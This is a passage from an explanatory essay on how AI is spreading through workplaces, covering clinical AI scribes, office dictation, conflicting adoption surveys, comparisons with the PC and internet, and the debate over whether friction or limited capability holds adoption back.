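Doctors adopted speech recognition well before most office workers did. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, were dictating to tape recorders long before computers could recognize speech. They work in quiet reading rooms, need their eyes for the images, and use a limited vocabulary that early software could handle. Hospitals paid typists to transcribe the tapes, which could take a day or more. During the 2000s many hospitals replaced the typists with speech recognition, even though radiologists then had to correct the errors themselves.

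Since 2023 many other doctors have started using ambient AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft a clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. Using one requires far less change in behavior than dictation, because the doctor and patient are already talking in a private room. Writing notes without a scribe is also unusually burdensome. Sucharitrak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, cites a study in which doctors spent two hours on records and paperwork for every hour with patients. Some hospitals already paid people to take notes for doctors. One such program in two emergency departments cut doctors' documentation time by 36%, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

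*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, an early test using simulated consultations, found that AI scribes cut documentation time by 69%. The savings in real clinics have been much smaller.

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two AI scribes or to neither. Over two months, doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Doctors given Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, which could easily be chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the differences at 23 seconds a note for Nabla and five for DAX.

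The doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which partly explains the small averages. If all of Nabla's saving came from visits where doctors used it, it cut writing time in those visits by roughly a third, close to the result for human note-takers. It would probably save less in an average visit, since doctors likely used it where they expected it to help most.

A second randomized trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, gave 66 clinicians access to a scribe called Abridge in three waves. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that the scribe reduced documentation time by 30 minutes a day. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, however, work outside working hours fell by 30 minutes and time spent on notes fell by 21 minutes. The 21-minute figure agrees with the 0.36 hours in Consultant360's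 *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Burnout scores fell by 20%, but professional fulfillment did not improve significantly. About 800 clinicians in the system now use the software.

Sucharitrak describes a third trial, by Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in which doctors used two different scribes in turn. Burnout and time spent on notes both fell.

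Studies without random assignment also find small savings. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* describes a comparison of 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour day. Of the 1,357 adopters whose frequency of use was known, 780 used the scribe for fewer than half of their notes. Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, had observers time nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, but the consultations themselves did not get significantly shorter. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, also reports a modest saving, but the longer notes add to later reading.

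Doctors may overestimate how much time AI scribes save them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, software logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most doctors reported saving several hours a week. The logs covered only frequent users, who would be expected to save more time than the full group surveyed, so the difference in samples probably doesn't explain the gap.

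But time saved may be the wrong measure of how doctors benefit. In Singapore, clinicians spent 77% of the consultation looking at the patient when they used the scribe, compared with 70% without it. A researcher on the large American comparison told her employer, the hospital group Mass General Brigham, that the time saved was unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. Checking a draft may be less tiring than writing a note at the end of a long day. However, doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so some may have reported less burnout because they expected to feel better.

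| Question | Dictation in open offices | Radiology dictation | AI scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the obstacle lie in the technology or in the institution? | The technology until about 2016, then shared rooms and habit | Mostly the technology | Mostly the technology, which had to turn a conversation into a note |
| Can one person adopt alone? | Yes, but the neighbors have to listen | Usually not, the hospital buys the system | Not entirely: the hospital buys it, then each doctor chooses when to use it |
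| Is the old method still good enough? | Yes for people who type well | No, typists were slow and expensive | No, notes take up hours of a doctor's day |
| Can newcomers bypass incumbents? | Yes, a new firm can plan its office around talking | Rarely, since hospitals are hard to replace | Rarely, but new vendors can sell to existing hospitals |

The medical cases suggest that offices faced obstacles besides the technology's limited capability. Radiologists accepted less accurate speech recognition than office workers could get in 2016, because they worked in quiet rooms and their alternative was expensive. AI scribes are weaker evidence because they also needed language models that could summarize a conversation, which were not available in 2016.

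### Whispering to the computer

In 2025 and 2026, people in some offices began talking to their computers. Il Post's *Tanti preferiscono parlarci, con le AI* (2026) describes a growing habit of giving spoken instructions to AI, especially at work. Many early users are programmers. According to The Week's *The changing sounds of the office*, more and more of them dictate instructions to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

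Language models weaken several of the old objections. Dictation apps now use them to remove hesitations and repair sentences before the text appears. An AI agent can also usually work out what a rambling or slightly garbled instruction means, so the speaker often doesn't need to correct it, and the five seconds per error in the earlier formula fall towards zero. No colleague has to listen to the recording, either. Brejlová's *Klávesnice může být příští obětí umělé inteligence* even describes some users who contradict Shneiderman by putting their thoughts in order as they talk to the computer. Shneiderman could still be right about contracts and reports, because speech may suit a loose set of instructions better than a finished document.

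Firm numbers on office dictation are scarce, and many come from companies that sell it. The dictation app Wispr Flow has more than 2.5 million downloads and users in 270 of the 500 largest American companies, according to Huxiu, but that could mean only a few employees in each company. New Atlas' *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer* reports that the app's maker, Wispr, raised $280 million at a valuation of $2 billion. The funding shows that investors expect growth, but it doesn't measure how many people have stopped typing.

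The objection that voice interfaces would make offices noisy has proved accurate. *Don't Throw Out the Keyboard in the AI Revolution* (Lee, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that once-quiet offices in Silicon Valley had become "dens of din." One investor told the *Journal* that visiting a start-up was like entering an expensive call center. Engineers at Ramp, a credit-card company, wear gaming headsets to talk to AI assistants, according to Digital Today. But the noise has not stopped workers from using voice tools. *AI Dictation Tools Turn Offices Into Louder, More Vocal Workspaces* (Allwork.Space, 2026) describes workers whispering, wearing headphones, or moving to another room. A company called Subtle sells $250 earbuds designed to pick up a whisper in a crowded room. Telephone users similarly limited interruptions by having a clerk answer first.

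Embarrassment may fade as more people dictate. According to Business Report's *The next phase of AI at work?*, Wispr's leaders argue that talking to a computer will soon feel as normal as tapping on a phone. They have an interest in saying so, but people did get used to video calls.

Dictating at work carries two privacy risks. A dictation app may send recordings to another company's servers, although some products, such as the free app Handy described by New Atlas, process speech on the user's own computer. People nearby may also overhear, which no change to the software can fully prevent. Frost (2026), in *How much office talk is absorbed by technology?*, adds that phones, voice assistants and AI notetakers can record conversations in meeting rooms. Frost works for a security consultancy that benefits from such worries, but a lawyer discussing a client's case or a manager writing about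 a dismissal has good reason to share them.

At least in technology companies, concerns about noise and privacy have so far affected where and how people dictate more than whether they do. These companies are well suited to dictation because their staff give AI long instructions all day and their managers often encourage dictating. Edward Kim, a co-founder of the payroll-software company Gusto, has told employees to experiment with dictation and expects the office of the future to sound like a sales floor. An accounting firm whose staff mostly check figures and edit documents would benefit less from dictation but have to deal with the same noise.

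Confident forecasts have returned too. Paul Sephton of the headset maker Jabra predicted in Fortune (2025) that speaking would replace typing at work, and that people entering the workforce around 2030 might never know an office without voice technology. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called clicking and typing a phase. Huxiu predicts that the keyboard will survive as a backup and that offices will add soundproof booths and talking areas. A company that has just signed a ten-year lease on an open-plan floor may be slow to build them, much as mill owners were slow to replace buildings designed around a steam engine.

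## How far has AI spread through workplaces?

Reliable figures on office dictation are scarce, but many surveys cover workplace AI in general. Around the turn of 2026, surveys put AI use at 18% of American firms, 41% of American workers, and 69% of firms across four rich countries. These figures can all be accurate, because the surveys differ in who answers, what they count as use, and how much weight they give large firms.

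### Counting firms and counting people

The 18% comes from the US Census Bureau, which regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the answers from November 2025 to January 2026. The 18% figure counts each firm once, regardless of size. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share to 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI.

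It matters whether adoption rates are weighted by firm or by employment, because a small share of firms employs most workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve comparison of three surveys, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of American firms but provide 56% of jobs. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and provide 27% of jobs.

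Surveys of the same workplaces can correctly report very different rates of AI adoption, depending on what they measure. Suppose a town has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000. Fifteen of the small firms use AI, and so does the large one. The adoption rate is 16% if a survey counts firms equally and 58% if it weights them by employment, since 1,150 of the town's 1,990 workers are at a firm that uses AI. If only a third of those 1,150 people use AI themselves, a survey of workers would find a rate of 19%.

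But weighting explains less than a quarter of the disagreement. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to senior executives, implies that 78% of American employees worked at firms that used AI in November 2025. Weighting raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. Allen thinks different samples and units of analysis are probably the main reason the surveys disagree, but much of the remaining gap probably comes from what the two groups of respondents count as using AI.

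### What counts as use

Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services." According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), that wording was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails. The new question asks about AI in any business function, including marketing, accounting and hiring.

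Under the old wording, adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level just under 10%. By December, it was about 18% under the new wording. In manufacturing, reported use was 159% higher under the new wording than under the old. A chart that joins the two series will therefore show a surge in late 2025, mostly because the question changed.

Even the new question may miss light use. In the Census data, 23% of firms said their workers used AI for work tasks, but only 18% said the firm used it. Some employees evidently use a chatbot without their company having decided to adopt one. About a tenth of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Senior executives know more about what their firms buy, but Allen suggests they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

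Surveys of executives and finance managers produce the highest figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Its American data come from the same Atlanta survey that Allen used, so it doesn't independently confirm Allen's result. *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don’t?* (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026) reports that more than 70% of euro-area firms used AI in late 2025, but only 7% of firms described their use as significant. The other nine-tenths of AI-using firms used it infrequently or moderately, and many might have answered no to the old Census question.

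When pollsters ask workers instead, the share who use AI depends on how often someone has to use it to count as a user. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published its most recent analysis, Meyer (2026), *AI, jobs and prices*, on November 27, 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026), 44% of workers in the bank's consumer survey used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily. An ECB study from August had found that 52% used AI for work at all. Workers expected only 46% of people in their own sector to be using AI within five years, perhaps because many don't realize how common it already is among their colleagues.

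| Who answers | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | The same | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US workers | Any use of generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| US employees | Use at least a few times a week | Aug 2026 | 32% |
| US employees | Use at least a few times a year | Aug 2026 | 53% |
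| Euro area workers | Any use for work | 2026 | 52% |
| Executives in four countries | The firm uses AI | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 69% |
| Euro area firms | Any use, however infrequent | Late 2025 | over 70% |
| Euro area firms | Significant use | Late 2025 | 7% |
| US executives, weighted by employment | The firm has adopted AI | Nov 2025 | 78% |

Even surveys that seem to ask the same thing get different results. The ECB found that 26% of workers used AI in 2024, while *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) puts the share at 12% for the same year. The ECB surveys only 11 euro area countries. Henseke's data cover 35 European countries, where adoption ranged from under 3% to about 25%, and come from interviews held mostly in the first half of the year.

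Gallup has produced two different figures for the share of US employees who have not used AI at work. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a study by Gallup and two other organizations that found 54%, while Gallup's regular poll implies 47%. A gap of a few points between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that AI use has changed.

People who repeat these figures also confuse the share of employees with the share of organizations. Gallup found that 49% of employees say their organization has integrated AI, but further down the same page this becomes 49% of organizations. In the imaginary town above, the same mistake would turn 16% of firms into 58%.

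### Growth since 2024

Repeating the same survey question is the safest way to measure growth. In the ECB's survey, the share of workers who use AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Adoption has grown more slowly among American firms. The share using AI in the Census Bureau's surveys stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, ending at 19.8%. It grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. About 40% of firms in the information sector used AI in May, compared with 14% in retail.

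Gallup has asked American employees about AI every quarter. The table's figures come from Gallup's results for late 2025 and August 2026, and from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026).

| Period | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily | Employer has integrated AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 38% |
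| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

Growth in the first column is slowing, from four points to two to one. Daily use has risen by a third over the same period and shows no sign of slowing. The share of people who use AI at all may be approaching a ceiling while existing users find more to do with it. Email at work levelled off in a similar way in the early 2000s. But four data points are too few to fit an S-curve with any confidence, and later products may not have the same ceiling as today's chatbots.

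Some industries also use AI much more than the average for the whole workforce. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries that Gallup tracks, the share was between 8% and 17%.

### Hours of use and hours saved

Most people who use AI at work use it for a small part of the week. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI in a typical week, but their average was 1.5 hours, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. In the Atlanta survey, 35% of executives reported using it for up to an hour a week and another 29% for one to five hours. Executives may be unusually light users, since they spend much of their work time in meetings.

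Other workers report larger benefits. In the ECB's survey, AI users employed it on about three days a week, and the median user estimated that it saved three hours, or 7.7% of working time. If 52% of workers use AI and each saves 7.7% of their time, the saving across the whole workforce is

0.52 × 7.7% ≈ 4%

This would be a large gain for a technology that most workers had not used two years earlier. The calculation is rough, because it treats the median user's saving as the average. It also relies on people's own estimates, which may be too high, as doctors' estimates for AI scribes seem to have been.

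By contrast, more than 90% of executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, which Yotzov and colleagues measured as sales per employee. Workers' and executives' answers are compatible if workers overestimate the time they save, or if that time doesn't lead to more sales. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour improving it, catching up on email or going home. Time savings that began only in the past year would also have little effect on a three-year change.

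EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) offers some support for the workers' view. In the ECB's June 2026 survey, 56% of AI users said they completed more work and 47% said its quality improved. These are again workers' impressions that nobody checked against their output.

### Which tasks?

The Census Bureau asked firms about AI use in 15 business functions, including finance, customer service and research. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of adopters, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%. Use by individual workers was similarly narrow. In 65% of the firms whose workers used AI, workers used it for three or fewer kinds of task, most often writing, analyzing documents and searching for information.

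Employees report much the same. In the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users told Gallup they used AI for writing and editing, and 49% for search or research. Only 16% used it for coding and 16% for automation. Frequent users were nearly three times as likely as others to use it for coding and automation.

People who use AI for more purposes also report larger benefits. Among employees with one or two uses, 45% said AI had improved their productivity, compared with 90% of those with seven or more. Kemp warns against concluding that adding uses causes the improvement. A programmer whose work suits AI will probably find more uses and larger gains than a receptionist, however much each of them experiments.

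### From chatting to delegating

Software logs don't depend on people's memory or on how a survey question is worded. *How Organizations Use AI* uses logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organizations. It measures use in output tokens, the pieces of words that a language model generates. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026.

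About half of that growth came from organizations that were already customers in June 2025. For every unit of text they generated that month, they generated about four in March 2026 and new customers generated about three, for a total of seven. Existing customers therefore added about three of the six new units.

Growth in tokens can overstate growth in useful work, because a new model that writes longer answers raises the count even if nobody asks more questions. The research team consisted of OpenAI employees and paid contractors, and the data leave out organizations that use other companies' products. Still, a fourfold increase in nine months is hard to explain by longer answers alone. Among these customers, at least, intensity of use rose far faster than Gallup's count of users.

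Growth sped up at the same time, in early 2026, for customers that had joined at different times. If growth had depended only on how long an organization had spent learning to use ChatGPT, it would have sped up first among the older customers. The timing better fits a change that reached everyone at once, such as a better product.

Use within these organizations extends beyond programmers. Six months after the average organization adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users and executives about 9%. Many users had no usable job title, so the true shares are probably higher. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same organization. Larger companies were more likely to buy the product but used it less per employee, so a list of famous customers is weak evidence of how much their staff use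 it.

Almost all of this activity was conversation. OpenAI's enterprise customers can also use Codex, an agent that can do programming work on its own, but it generated only a small part of their output up to March 2026. An employee who asks a chatbot to improve a paragraph still decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. Delegating a whole task to an agent requires more complementary change, since someone has to give the agent access to files and decide who checks its work. In Gallup's poll from the second quarter of 2026, 16% of employees who used AI used it for automation, or about 8% of all employees. That figure includes simple automation as well as agents, so it is best read as an upper limit on the share of employees who used agents to automate their work.

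### Have workplaces changed?

There are few signs so far that firms have reorganized around AI. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organizations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their own productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization got work done. A lower threshold than "strongly agree" would give a higher figure, but the contrast is still large. In Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), frequent users reported spending less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in how they worked with colleagues.

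*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66% of firms that used AI did so only to help people with their tasks, and that 2% had reduced employment because of it. Henseke found no detectable effect of AI on which tasks European workers performed, but the workers were interviewed in 2024, when few people used AI.

Chaloupka and colleagues found that more than 84% of firms that use AI intensively had invested in it, compared with 33% of moderate users. The intensive users planned to devote about a fifth of their total investment in 2026 to AI. Most AI-using firms in the euro area had thus spent little or nothing on AI beyond the tools their staff could already open in a browser. In the Census data, firms that use AI more broadly tend to perform better, but successful firms can also afford more experiments, so the direction of causation is uncertain.

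### What customers pay

Revenue is a useful check on surveys, because a firm that keeps paying for AI presumably finds it worth the money. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. Sales that large would be unlikely if businesses were only trying out chatbots.

But revenue doesn't measure how many people use AI. A company that buys 10,000 employees a subscription at $20 a month pays $2.4 million a year. A company whose 100 programmers each run $100 worth of agents a day, 240 days a year, pays the same. AI has reached every employee in the first company but may have reached only one in a hundred in the second. Allen raises the possibility that a few areas, such as software engineering, could generate enough demand to justify the industry's investment. Revenue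 can therefore grow rapidly while AI spreads slowly in most occupations.

The total is also an imperfect measure of use at work. It includes payments from people who use a chatbot at home and from start-ups spending their investors' money. It leaves out other AI companies and everyone who uses a free version.

### Faster than the PC?

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, makes the best-known comparison with earlier technologies. It counts from the first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, at home or at work. The PC had reached about 20% after three years, and the internet had reached the same level after two. Counting only use at work, generative AI had spread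 about as fast as the PC.

Their 2025 update for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that the overall share had risen to about 55% in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. The internet had reached about 30% at a comparable point after its introduction. Workplace use has also grown. The figure of 41% of American workers in November 2025 comes from their survey, and Henseke cites a later figure from them of 43% for early 2026. Generative AI thus reached about the same share of workers in a little over three years as the internet and email had by 2003, eight years after the internet opened to commerce.

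The starting date affects this result, as it did with hybrid corn. Office workers had email long before 1995, and programmers could use language models before ChatGPT. Counting from the first users instead of the first popular product would make the adoption of both technologies look slower.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two other objections in their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The first is that a PC was expensive, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The basic IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, without a monitor. Generative AI also reached people who already had the necessary devices and an internet connection, partly because the PC and the internet had spread before it.

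This objection explains why AI spread quickly, since a cheaper technology faces less friction, but it doesn't show that adoption was slow. The next chatbot will also be cheap and run on the same devices, so a forecaster can reasonably use the recent figures to predict how quickly workers will try it. The objection is a stronger reason not to conclude from the comparison that people value AI more than they valued the PC. It also matters for products that cost much more than a subscription. A hospital that has to connect an AI system to its patient records, train its staff and check the results faces expenses closer to those of an early computer buyer.

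The second objection is that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology. It counts someone who consults a chatbot once a month the same as someone who works at a computer all day. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that, in the original study, generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They thought it quite possible that, by some measures, AI had spread much more slowly than the PC.

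Workers have used AI more heavily since then. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that workers spent 5.7% of their hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% the previous November. The share of workers who used it daily rose by about a third in the year to November 2025, but only to 12%. On these figures, Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the number of users overstates how much work involves AI, though the gap between the two is narrowing.

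Adoption counts for earlier technologies also overstated use, since they included executives who left their computer to a secretary and farmers who had planted only a little hybrid corn. A fair test would compare the hours people spent on PCs in 1984 with the hours they spent on AI in 2025. Without that data, the comparison is evidence of how quickly people started using AI, but not of which technology took over more of their work.

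Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart that ranks products by how long they took to reach 100 million users, which ChatGPT did in about two months. The chart is a poor guide to workplaces because opening a free account takes a minute and requires no commitment. It also compares ChatGPT with products that appeared when fewer people were online. The chart mostly shows that ChatGPT was easy to try, which Rogers calls high trialability. The best reply to critics of the chart is that regular use at work was still rising three and a half years later in both the American and the European surveys, which would not have happened if ChatGPT had been a fad.

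It is too early to compare speeds for the last stage, in which firms change how they work. Factories took about four decades to reorganize around electric motors, and ChatGPT has been available for only four years. We would expect offices to look much the same in 2026 as they did in 2022 if firms are reorganizing around AI as slowly as factories did around electric motors, but also if many firms are about to reorganize much faster.

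## Is AI held back by friction or by what it cannot yet do?

By the autumn of 2026, about half of American employees had used AI at work, but most used it for only a small part of the week, and few firms had reorganized around it. People who agree on these facts disagree about the cause. If the main obstacles are within firms, a better model will change little, but if models can't yet do most office work, adoption could speed up abruptly once they can.

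### Three explanations

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI improves quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so better technical design can't remove them. They also often find that AI speeds up work that wasn't the bottleneck. Suppose a town takes 30 days to approve a building permit, and an official spends two of them drafting it. If AI drafts the permit instantly, the applicant still waits 28 days for inspections, public notices and signatures. By this reasoning, neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. However, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

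In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) dismissed slow diffusion as "cope," an excuse for models that can't do the work. He argued that AI should be easier to adopt than a new employee is to hire. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and use what its other copies had learned. Hiring a stranger also risks a bad choice, which a firm could avoid by running more copies of a model that had already proved itself. Firms hire people constantly despite that risk, so an AI as able as a person should spread faster than new staff do. Patel also quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who pointed out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly and that an equally able AI could do the same. In Patel's view, current models mainly lack a person's ability to learn on the job.

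Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these two. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, he expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "extremely fast, but not instant." A developer can start using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, almost at once. At a large company, lawyers have to review it, security staff have to approve it, and someone has to set up everyone's accounts. Its supporters also have to persuade senior managers to spend perhaps $50 million, and those managers have to explain to the people below them why 3,000 developers should get it. Amodei thought that trillions of dollars in revenue would probably follow a year or two after AI matched Nobel Prize winners, though he could imagine it taking five years.

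Patel's comparison with hiring is more convincing about training than about permission to practice. A newly hired lawyer already has a license, which the state can take away for misconduct. An equally able AI has no license and no career to lose. Licensing can delay skilled immigrants too, such as foreign doctors, who may need years to requalify. But most office jobs require no license, so it is harder to explain why an AI that could do them would go unused.

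Amodei accepted part of Patel's case. He agreed that AI did not yet match Nobel Prize winners across the board, though he had a hunch it would within a year or two. He also said that a missing skill, operating ordinary software through the screen as an office worker does, was "blocking deployment". Scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from around 15% to 65–70% in about 15 months, but he thought models still had to become more reliable.

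In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI would soon automate AI research. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Eleven days later, he still argued that AI lacked important abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor." If he is right about both the missing abilities and how soon they will arrive, adoption could stay modest for a few years and then rise very fast.

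### Two offices with the same adoption rate

Slow adoption can't show who is right, because both friction and incapacity produce it. Suppose that AI can reliably do a share c of an office's tasks, and that the office lets it do a share p of those. The share of tasks that AI does is then

share = c × p

In the table, AI does 12% of the tasks in both imaginary offices.

| | AI can do (c) | Office allows (p) | AI does now | With a better model (c = 90%) | With no friction (p = 100%) |
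|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly incapacity | 15% | 80% | 12% | 72% | 15% |
| Mostly friction | 80% | 15% | 12% | 13.5% | 80% |

A survey would show no difference between these offices, yet a better model would transform one and barely affect the other. Arguments about real figures often have this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Doctors may have held back because of liability and habit, or because the chatbots of 2024 weren't good enough at diagnosis.

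Patel's evidence from revenue has the same weakness. In December 2025 he noted that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and put AI companies' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of that. He took this as proof that the models were far less capable than people. But revenue would also be low if capable models were held up in legal review, or if AI were doing a lot of work cheaply. A firm that pays $1 for a task that used to cost $50 in wages adds only $1 to an AI company's sales. By July 2026, when Todd put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion, the gap had shrunk to a few hundredfold.

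The formula also hides the main disagreement, over whether p rises when c does. Amodei told Patel that many large customers found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. In those companies, a better product also reduced the friction. Patel would expect p to approach 100% once AI can learn a job as a person does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect p to stay low for reasons that have little to do with c. They are turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a particular field. They accept that their claims about outside barriers would face a harder test once agents pass such thresholds. If adoption in that field then took off within months, that would be strong evidence against their claims.

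### One product, many firms

One way to separate the two causes is to compare how quickly different firms adopt the same model. Amodei made an informal comparison of this kind, saying that a start-up adopts a product such as Claude Code many months before a large food company does, although developers at either could use it equally well. On his account, friction delays adoption by months rather than decades. But a food company may take much longer to reorganize its work than to adopt the tool.

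*How Organizations Use AI* compares American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise with those that didn't. The median buyer had annual revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-buyer. By 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, buyers had also accumulated more selling, general and administrative spending per employee. Economists use this spending as a rough measure of a firm's organization because it includes management, training and internal systems. All of these companies could buy the same product, so the model's limitations can't easily explain why only some did.

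The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of friction. A company with more office work spends more on administration and also has more for a chatbot to do. When the analysis left out technology and research-heavy industries, the link with administrative spending was half as strong and no longer statistically significant. Some of the "non-buyers" may also have been using a competitor's AI.

Remote work gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) asked whether hiring more remote workers during the pandemic made it easier for firms to adopt generative AI afterwards. A correlation wouldn't answer this, because a well-run firm might be quick to do both. Schubert therefore looked at outside pressure to offer remote work. A firm that competes for staff with employers who offer it has to offer it too, whatever its managers think of new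 technology.

When this pressure increased the share of remote job postings in 2021 and 2022 by ten percentage points, it raised the share of postings that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024 by 0.4 points. When Schubert compared occupations within the same firm, the increase was 0.7 points. Estimates that used long commutes as the source of pressure also showed an increase. This is probably because remote work forced firms to move their data online, improve security and hire technical staff and managers, which later made AI easier to introduce. Firms without that preparation had access to the same chatbots but had more to do before they could use them.

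Schubert measured what firms wrote in job advertisements, which may miss employees who quietly use a chatbot. The data end in September 2024, before agents could do much office work. The effect was larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office, and Schubert suggests that these firms turned to AI to avoid the difficulties of managing people remotely. If so, part of the effect came from a stronger motive to adopt AI rather than weaker obstacles.

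ChatGPT's "thinking" models are a clearer case of friction, because few people used them until GPT-5 began selecting them automatically, although GPT-5 was also a new model. *How Organizations Use AI* describes a speed-up in early 2026 among both old and new customers. This is evidence that limits in what AI could do had been holding companies back, because hundreds of them are unlikely to have cleared their own legal and security hurdles in the same few months. On this evidence, friction better explains which firms are ahead, and product improvements better explain when all of them speed up.

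### Inside the AI companies

Friction should be lowest at the companies that make AI. Their staff know the tools, their managers want staff to use them, and nobody has to send confidential files to an outside supplier. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users ran up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. If agents still fail there, office politics and slow procurement are unlikely to be the reason.

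OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, examined how much these agents speed up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October, agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

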